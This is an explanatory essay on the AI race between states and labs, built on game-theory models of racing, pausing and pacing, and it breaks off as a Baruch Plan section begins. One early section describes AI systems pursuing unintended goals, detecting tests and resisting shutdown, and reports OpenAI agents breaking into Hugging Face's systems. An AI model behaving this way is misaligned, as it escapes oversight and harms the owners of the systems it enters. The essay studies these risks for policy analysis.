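# Racing and restraint between states and AI companies facing existential risk

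## What the race is and who is in it

The AI race is the competition among a handful of companies, and between the United States and China, to build more capable artificial intelligence than any that exists today. The nearer goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent people. The further goal is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Rivalry becomes a race when each side develops faster, or takes more risks, because it fears that the other will get there first.

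Many of the people building these AI systems think the systems pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Rivals have feared their own weapons before and have sometimes agreed to limits, but it is still unclear what conditions lead them to agree.

Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as its preferred name for AI in general, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States leads the world in superintelligence. He was claiming a lead in AI, not saying that the United States had built a machine smarter than everyone.

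### Why the builders are worried

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, train a model on very large amounts of data and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the trainers want. They do not write the model's goals line by line. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this process can go wrong. Trainers can see what a system does but largely not why, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so the system might behave quite differently in use. Frontier models can also frequently tell when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result weaker evidence than it seems. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without an off switch, so a system could cause harm without being malicious or conscious.

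Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* classes the episode as a loss-of-control incident, but it does not meet the definition above because OpenAI could still contain its agents.

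In May 2023, the heads of three leading American labs signed a one-sentence statement from a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders had not signed. The signatories of the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also include two co-founders of xAI, professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and researchers at the Chinese companies ByteDance and SenseTime.

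Journalists immediately asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, as in the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). AP reported similar suspicion in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development and some critics thought they were courting investors ahead of stock-market listings. Commercial motives may explain why some executives give such warnings, but they don't explain why many academics with no product to sell signed the one in 2023.

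A second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, asked for much more. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, has since counted 134,015 signatures. In arms control, an agreed ban on a type of development until stated conditions are met is called a moratorium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, rejects that word. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that the proposal merely requires adequate safety measures. A lab could sign the 2023 sentence without changing anything it does, whereas the prohibition sought in 2025 would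 stop work that many leading companies have announced as their aim for the coming decade.

### The labs and the power of their governments

In the United States, the main labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In China, they include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI. The best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and the six leading Chinese companies together earn roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Most of them publish their best models for anyone to download, and a government that later wanted to limit AI could not recall the copies people had already made.

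The US government has considerable power over the country's AI labs, though little of it comes from laws written for AI. Congress passed the Defense Production Act to mobilise industry for war. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have since stretched it into a general tool of economic intervention. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report their safety tests to the government (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The Trump administration cancelled the reporting requirements.

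Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration in 2026 showed other powers a president can use against an AI company. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defense secretary moved to label it a supply-chain risk to national security. On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of its models, and it lifted them on 30 June. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) recounts that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the Defense Department remove the company's products from its systems. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according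 to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has since vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against labs that do not cooperate, in an interview that appears in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

So there are ways to restrain a lab. But the February measures punished a company for insisting on limits on the government's use of its models, and did nothing to slow the training of new ones.

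Outsiders can see less of Beijing's control over its labs. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI development partly to Beijing's policy focus and partly to constraints on the industry.

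### Two races, each an argument for the other

The companies race one another for customers, capital and researchers. In March 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. It warned that labs had reason to cut corners on safety to release products sooner. The letter received more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

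The states are racing, or believe they are racing, for military and economic power. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race".

People use the rivalry between states to excuse the rivalry between companies. Trump says that unhindered development at home is the key to beating China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, argues that democracies can do so only as far as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. An argument for racing until the lead is comfortable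 sets no point at which to stop unless someone says how large that lead must be.

A company's product can also be taken as evidence about its country. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that DeepSeek, until then little known, released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, and within days the Democratic leader in the Senate was speaking of AI's "Sputnik moment". After the 2025 statement, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to invest over 53 billion dollars in working toward superintelligence. It concluded that a pause by one country alone would give China an enormous advantage.

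It is doubtful that Beijing is racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has allowed some advanced chips to go to China. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that American actors almost entirely constructed the story of a race. Chinese labs are certainly ambitious. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and gives the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. The ambitions of companies are only weak evidence about a state programme, though the Chinese government may decide to race if it hears often enough that it is already in one.

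### Why rivals who fear the same outcome may still race

A security dilemma arises when the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Drivers buy heavy cars for protection in a crash, but each heavy car endangers the people in light ones, who then buy heavy cars too. Nobody ends up safer, even though none of the drivers meant any harm. A government that wants powerful AI only to defend its networks puts its rival in the same position, because the rival can see the capability but has to guess its purpose.

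In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Suppose two shopkeepers on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. Each would gain customers by opening while the other is closed, and lose customers by closing while the other is open. So both open, and work seven days for the trade they used to do in six. Promising to close would not help much, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

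In the trust game, also called the stag hunt, restraint is each player's best choice as long as they expect it of the others. For example, an audience smells smoke in a theatre. If everybody walks to the exits, everybody gets out, and nobody gains by running, since running starts a crush. But if the others run, a person who walks may not reach the door.

Critics of a moratorium describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States falls behind if it stops and China continues. Roussel and colleagues object that an uncontrolled superintelligence would ruin winner and loser alike. A government that fears this enough gains nothing by racing against a rival that has stopped, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game. In their account, this change depends on how dangerous governments believe the technology is, whatever the true danger. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer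 reviewed, and they concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present.

The distinction matters because shopkeepers in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty for opening on Sunday, or some other change that makes cheating less profitable, while people in a trust game mostly need good reason to believe that the others will walk.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish three dangers in a race to superintelligence, one of which is being overtaken. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. The stakes look high because AI that helps build better AI might turn a short lead into a decisive one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in 2024 that America should therefore race, since a sizeable lead would give it time to work on safety. His plan requires China to do nothing while its rival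 acquires the means to disarm it. It also requires the American government to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that it would. Other analysts think spies would soon erase any advantage.

War is a familiar danger of arms races. Faster military AI leaves less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each believe they would win. If either feared that the other's AI could soon find its submarines or stop its missiles, it might strike while it still could. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a war to begin.

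There are reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless would be extremely risky. The political scientist James Fearon also expects countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues grant much of this, but answer that even unfounded fears can make a state quick to attack.

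The remaining danger, loss of control, is new. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so a race shortens the time for safety research and draws people and money away from it. Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn. Even well-meaning labs will disagree about what is safe, and then the least cautious of them decides how much risk everyone faces. Moving faster is the obvious protection against being overtaken, but it makes both other dangers worse.

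Yet the risk of losing control of a superintelligence also gives rivals a shared interest that they lacked in earlier races, because no state gains if its rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rivals could share AI safety methods in the same way.

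### Whether superintelligence is near

All of this could be premature. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts collectively gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved closer, and as of 2026 many expect AGI within a decade. A few researchers, including four who published in *Nature* that year, argue that human-level AI has already arrived. The Future of Life Institute claims that leading experts expect superintelligence in under ten years, but it is not a neutral source because it is campaigning for a ban.

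The philosopher David Thorstad in 2025 and the writer Tom Reed in 2026 argued against the idea that AI improving AI would cause an explosion of capability. Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre stress that brilliant inventions still have to be procured and produced. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that is assumed to be inconceivable. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. Roussel and colleagues, who want a moratorium taken seriously, accept that no one is certain superintelligence is possible.

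If superintelligence is impossible, the gravest form of loss of control cannot happen. The other dangers remain, at least in part, because a government can start a war over a weapon that would never have worked. If superintelligence is possible but distant, there is less reason to hurry and more time to negotiate.

### Four questions for every case

AI companies and governments have faced a choice between racing and restraint since 2023. Past rivals faced versions of this choice over atomic bombs, battleships, missiles and germ weapons. The cases can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

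1. Who led, and who was believed to lead? A lead is how far one side is ahead, in capability or in months. Governments act on the perceived lead, which can be badly wrong.

2. What would each side have given up? A pause stops some or all development for a time. Pacing lets development continue, but no faster than safety work can keep up. A moratorium lasts until its conditions are met, which may be never. Each costs the leader and the follower different things.

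3. How did the parties check compliance? Verification covers whatever means they had, from inspectors to seismographs. It has to work fast enough to prevent breakout, in which one side leaves or secretly breaks a limit and gains an advantage before the others can respond.

4. What happened? Some limits held, some collapsed, and at least one side cheated for years on a treaty it had signed.

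## What formal models say about leads, risk and secrecy

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A modeller lists what each side can do, puts a value on every combination of choices, and looks for equilibria, which are combinations that neither side would want to leave on its own. Modellers can use this method to work out how bad a catastrophe must look, and how much rivals must know about each other, before a selfish player would rather hold back. They can't use it to predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

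### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a study. Two equally capable states each choose whether to race or pause. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state, no matter which one causes it. A state that races alone has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise wins. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 25%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win.

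Suppose the rival pauses. Pausing too is worth 0.5. Racing brings a safe win, worth 1, 85% of the time and a catastrophe, worth −C, 15% of the time, so its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing therefore has a higher expected value than pausing for any C below about 2.33.

If the rival races, a state that pauses either loses safely or suffers a catastrophe, for an average payoff of −0.15C. If it races too, its average payoff is 0.375 − 0.25C, because 75% of cases end safely and each state wins half of those. Racing is therefore the better choice if C is below 3.75.

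The game is a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 2.33 and a trust game if C is between 2.33 and 3.75. If C is above 3.75, a state does best by pausing even if its rival races. The table shows the average payoff to one state at three values of C.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.125 |
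| C = 3 (trust game) | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.45 | −0.375 |
| C = 5 (pausing always best) | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.75 | −0.875 |

A government with a C of 3 thinks the difference between defeat and catastrophe is three times as large as the difference between victory and defeat. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would probably choose a much higher C.

In the trust game, the amount of trust a state needs also depends on C. At C = 2.5, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 83% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 43% at C = 3 and 12.5% at C = 3.5, so fear of catastrophe can partly replace trust built through diplomacy.

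The result depends on how much risk the second racer adds. If the risk stayed at 15% with two racers, a state facing a racing rival would always gain by joining in, however terrible the catastrophe. People who say that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway are making this argument, which holds only if one more racer adds little risk. If the second racer doubled the risk to 30%, the trust game would disappear, and once C exceeded 2.33, pausing would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

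Researchers disagree about which of these games describes the AI race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, say it is a trust game. The usual case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman think anyone who accepts both assumptions should also expect the race to bring a serious risk of great-power war and loss of control. Abraham, Kavner and Moon include both possibilities in one model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, according to Roussel and colleagues. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives readers sliders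 to set their own estimates of doom.

### How a lead pays for safety

The states in the worked example are equal, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model with unequal competitors. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works rather than causing a disaster.

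A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 minus the team's enmity, a number between 0 and 1. A team does not mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

If two teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety s equals its lead Δ divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the laggard gets if it does. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ/e. If the leader were any more cautious, the laggard would do better by overtaking.

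With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, and a disaster is 70% likely. If the enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6. With no lead, safety is zero, even between teams that only mildly dislike each other. This is the formal version of Aschenbrenner's case for a large American lead, but in the formula, lowering the enmity works as well as lengthening the lead.

The results are bleak partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates completely. On the scale of the worked example, an enmity of 1 corresponds to a C of 0, and C exceeds 2.33 only when enmity is below 0.3. They note that some teams might prefer disaster to a rival's success, but they leave that case out. They also leave out the case that worries most AI researchers, in which disaster is far worse than losing to anyone.

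### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which each knows everybody's. Each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a ceiling, and a high ceiling means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a ceiling of 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when the teams know neither capability, 33% when each knows its own, and 42% when each knows both capabilities. With a ceiling of 4, the figures are 0%, 8% and 23%.

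A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. A reckless team can therefore win only if both teams are weak, which is unlikely when the maximum possible capability is high. When all capabilities are public, two evenly matched teams cut corners whether both are strong or both are weak. A team that does not know even its own capability cannot tell whether it needs to cut corners.

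Making capabilities public lowers the risk, however, when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a great deal. With enmity and the ceiling both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both teams' capabilities are public. The risk falls because a team that can see it is well behind, and does not greatly mind losing, stops trying to catch up.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model, in which the highest score always wins. Its measure of decisiveness sets how much a small advantage in performance improves the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, a weaker state can win by luck and gains little by skimping on safety. When it is high, even the smallest advantage decides the race. For states with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier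 than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below. States that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' are never in more danger than states that know their own.

Decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures, and it did in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in America, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly how long the work would take. It spent heavily and pressed on despite Edward Teller's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would help while nobody knows how to build superintelligence, but become dangerous once everybody thinks they do. Rivals act on how decisive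 they believe the race to be, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can by itself raise the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information, which is enough to illustrate their model but not to test it. In one case, Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would see they were beaten, but they believed they were behind and built intercontinental missiles as fast as they could. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case of private information because the Soviets never proved the claim. Since the boast was public and the US Air Force believed it, someone else might count it as a case of a large known gap,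 where the model predicts restraint.

### When catastrophe is worse than losing

Roussel and colleagues remove the limit on how bad a catastrophe can be. Their two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose either to race or to pause. Four quantities decide what is best:

- the capability gap between them;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if both benefit equally to 1 if the winner takes everything;
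- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- uncertainty about the technology, which makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races adds 0.15 to its effective capability but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They take the 15% figure from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave disasters on this scale at least a 10% chance, and they admit that such surveys are very uncertain. A pause in this model means maximum safety, and one of the two states still wins in the end.

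The model has four "worlds". In Preemption, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, the danger is so great that both pause.

Their formulas show how much the gap between the states matters. Suppose the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale). If the states are level, a race is the only stable outcome until the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, a mutual pause is also stable, but mistrust can keep the race going. If one state leads by 0.2, a mutual race stops being stable at about 1.4 instead of 8.9.

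This is because a small boost helps most when rivals are level. Between equals, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A laggard that is 0.5 behind raises its chance from less than 1% to about 3% by doing the same. Roussel and colleagues conclude that preemption dominates near parity. By their formulas, though, the pressure to race is slightly stronger at a gap of about 0.13 than at parity, and a race remains the only stable outcome there up to a cost of 3.1. At that gap, the laggard is close enough to overtake a frontrunner that pauses, and has less to lose than an equal would.

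Subversion begins once the gap is larger than that. With a lead of 0.2 and a cost of catastrophe between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner is secure enough to put caution first, even though it knows the laggard will race. The laggard's chance of winning then rises from 12% to 38%. A win by the laggard carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so the overall risk is just under 6%. A laggard that is hopelessly behind will race at even higher costs of catastrophe, but it wins so rarely that this adds little to the overall risk.

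*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a less worrying result for some rivals. In its model, a laggard does not use a risky technology before catching up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. The danger comes from a laggard that is both capable and hostile, which is probably how people in Washington would describe China, though diplomacy might change the hostility.

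Uncertainty about the technology does a lot to discourage racing. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the cost at which a mutual race between equals stops being stable from 8.9 to 2.2. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same effect, since high uncertainty in one model corresponds to low decisiveness in the other. Governments that doubt whether anyone can build superintelligence soon have less reason to run risks for it.

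### Keeping pace with safety

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues, players choose only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. It examines when profit-seeking firms would pace the frontier without a government making them. The paper appeared in September, twelve days after Amodei called for such pacing.

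Each firm picks a development speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the total it has developed so far. A safety threshold, which represents the capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster may strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold is still in danger until the threshold catches up, because the models it has already built remain too capable.

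A firm's profits rise with its own capability (the own gain) and fall with its rival's (the rival's drag). Theorem 1 of the paper compares the hazard with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is the own gain minus the rival's drag, multiplied by 1 minus the safety speed. The upper cutoff is the own gain multiplied by the same amount. For example, if the own gain is 2, the drag is 1, the safety speed is 0.5 and the hazard is constant above the threshold, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

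If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level on the threshold cannot keep pacing forever. Between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium but an unconditional race is not.

The cutoffs equal the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at a rate of 1 (its own gain of 2 minus the rival's drag of 1). If both pace, they move at half the speed and profits grow at 0.5. Slowing together therefore lowers growth by 0.5, which is worthwhile if the hazard it avoids is greater. A firm that slows alone loses 1.0, because its own gain falls from 2 to 1 while the rival's drag stays the same. When the hazard is between these two cutoffs, each firm wants to pace only if the other will, which is the trust game again.

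The unit of time is arbitrary, so a hazard of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of disaster per year. If a race would double both firms' profits every year, and everything else is kept in proportion, the cutoffs are about a 29% and a 50% chance of disaster per year. Firms would accept a 29% chance of annihilation every year because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm cares about a disaster only because its own profits end. They point out that firms which counted any of the harm to society would be more willing to pace.

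Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because a firm gives up less by keeping pace with it. At a safety speed of 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.2. Fiercer rivalry reduces only the lower cutoff. If the drag were 1.9 rather than 1, racing together would bring hardly any profit, and the lower cutoff would fall to 0.05. Two firms on the threshold would then prefer joint pacing at almost any hazard, but each would still want to race if it expected the other to. Trust is therefore most valuable to rivals whose gains come almost entirely at each other's expense.

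### Why the leader lets the follower catch up

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed. It earns more as it catches up, and its work adds no danger because the risk depends only on the leading firm's capability. The leader cannot persuade it to stay behind. If the leader races to protect its lead, it faces the hazard for as long as it keeps racing. If it paces at the threshold, the follower catches up, and both then have a reason to stay there.

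Whether the leader should slow down until the follower catches up depends on what it expects to happen afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a leader on the threshold at a capability of 0.20 and a follower at 0.10. If the follower will keep racing after catching up, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The leader should then race, because slowing down would give up its lead for only a short period of safety. If the follower will pace after catching up, the safety lasts and slowing down is the better choice.

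It can also be too late to slow down. When safety is far behind, waiting for it to catch up would take so long and be so risky that the leader prefers to race forever. Under these assumptions, a lab that plans to slow down once its systems are seriously dangerous may no longer want to by then.

A government might find any of this hard to accept. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but American officials talk about keeping a lead, and the leader in this equilibrium gives its lead away. *The IAEA Solution*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI and named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes another bargain. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep such a pact without anybody enforcing it. But when the prize for being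 ahead is large, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

### Hidden models and slow news

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see a lab's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model. A firm can then break out, as a state might, by violating an agreement to pace development and working at full speed until its rival discovers the hidden work. By the time the rival responds, the firm that cheated has a lead, which it keeps permanently because the rival can't develop faster than it does.

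The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits for the same numbers as before and a discount rate of 3, which they use in several examples. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to add one unit of capability.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
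| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Monitoring matters most when the danger is serious but not overwhelming. If the hazard is very low, no amount of openness will make firms hold back, and if it is high enough, they will hold back even if they can't see what their rivals are doing. In between, outside evaluators who work inside a lab could shorten the delay in detecting cheating. Firms might welcome them, since each firm benefits when its rival can see that it is not cheating.

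*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, but competition can still make that point far too late. In one example, two firms would stop when the hazard reached 0.3 if they always split the prize evenly, but might continue until it reached 0.8 if their shares depended on who was ahead.

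The outcome is worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops is still exposed to the danger while its unaware rival races on, and in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster, and faster detection can do harm. A firm that will learn promptly that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for proof before it stops too, so both wait. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is even faster.

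### Two disagreements between the models

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safer when they know less about each other, while Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing needs openness. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rival is before they make their only choice, which is how much to cut corners on safety. Knowing that a rival is close can then start a sprint. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, firms learn what their rival is doing while they can still respond. This gives each firm a reason to hold back, and knowing that a rival has kept to a limit can prevent a sprint. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information may play a different part where agreements are possible.

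Ideally, then, monitors would confirm that each side was within the capability limit without revealing which side was ahead. This would be difficult, because anyone who can tell whether a model is over the limit has a good idea of how capable it is. Revealing the ranking would do less harm if the limit were already in force, since rivals who learn that they are level have no reason to race while both keep to it.

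The models also differ on parity. It is the most dangerous position in the 2013 model and close to the most dangerous in that of Roussel and colleagues, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it is where pacing becomes permanent. The results differ because the older models assume that the race ends when somebody builds the decisive machine, which gives rivals who are level near the end a strong reason to rush. In the newer model, firms go on earning for as long as they survive, and a small lead brings only a little more profit. If a lead of a few months in superintelligence would let one side disarm the other, the older models are nearer the truth. If rivals could copy or counter an advance before it became decisive, parity might be the easiest position from which to reach an agreement. Nobody knows which is right, and this is probably the most important assumption these models make about AI.

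### More players, different fears and slower safety

The race has more than two competitors, and Armstrong and colleagues calculated the risk for any number of teams. With an enmity of 1 and a ceiling of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% if no team knows any capabilities, and from 42% to 67% if every team knows them all. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and the ceiling is high, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win. Fudenberg and Koh show that their result on stopping under perfect observation still holds with more firms, because each can see that the others have stopped. A merger of the two American leaders would help in most of these cases, but it would not change what either country believes about the other.

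The model's players also agree about how dangerous racing is, but real ones do not. In the worked example, a state that thinks racing alone carries a 15% risk will join a mutual pause once C passes 2.33, while one that puts the risk at 5% will break the pause unless C is above 9. If two governments both have a C of 3 but hold these different views, the more worried one has to expect the other to race, and its best reply is to race as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that when one state minds a disaster less than the other, the more careful state cuts its own safety in response.

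Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, the first safety institutes and President Biden's since-cancelled rules on reporting safety tests. They concede that their model ignores domestic politics, such as elections, which can make a short-term choice attractive to leaders even if it is bad for the state.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, but in practice much of the research happens inside the same labs. If a race takes resources from that research, pacing is more attractive than it is in the model. But some safety research may need the newest AI models, in which case slowing development would slow safety too. If pacing cut the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.25, the hazard would have to exceed 0.75, rather than 0.5, before two level firms preferred to pace. The firms in the model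 also know exactly where the safety threshold is, which no real lab does. Two labs that put the threshold in different places could each believe that they were keeping to the agreement and that the other was breaking it.

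## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the failure of international nuclear control

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up the atomic bomb. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, when no other country had the bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode as a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

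### Early proposals

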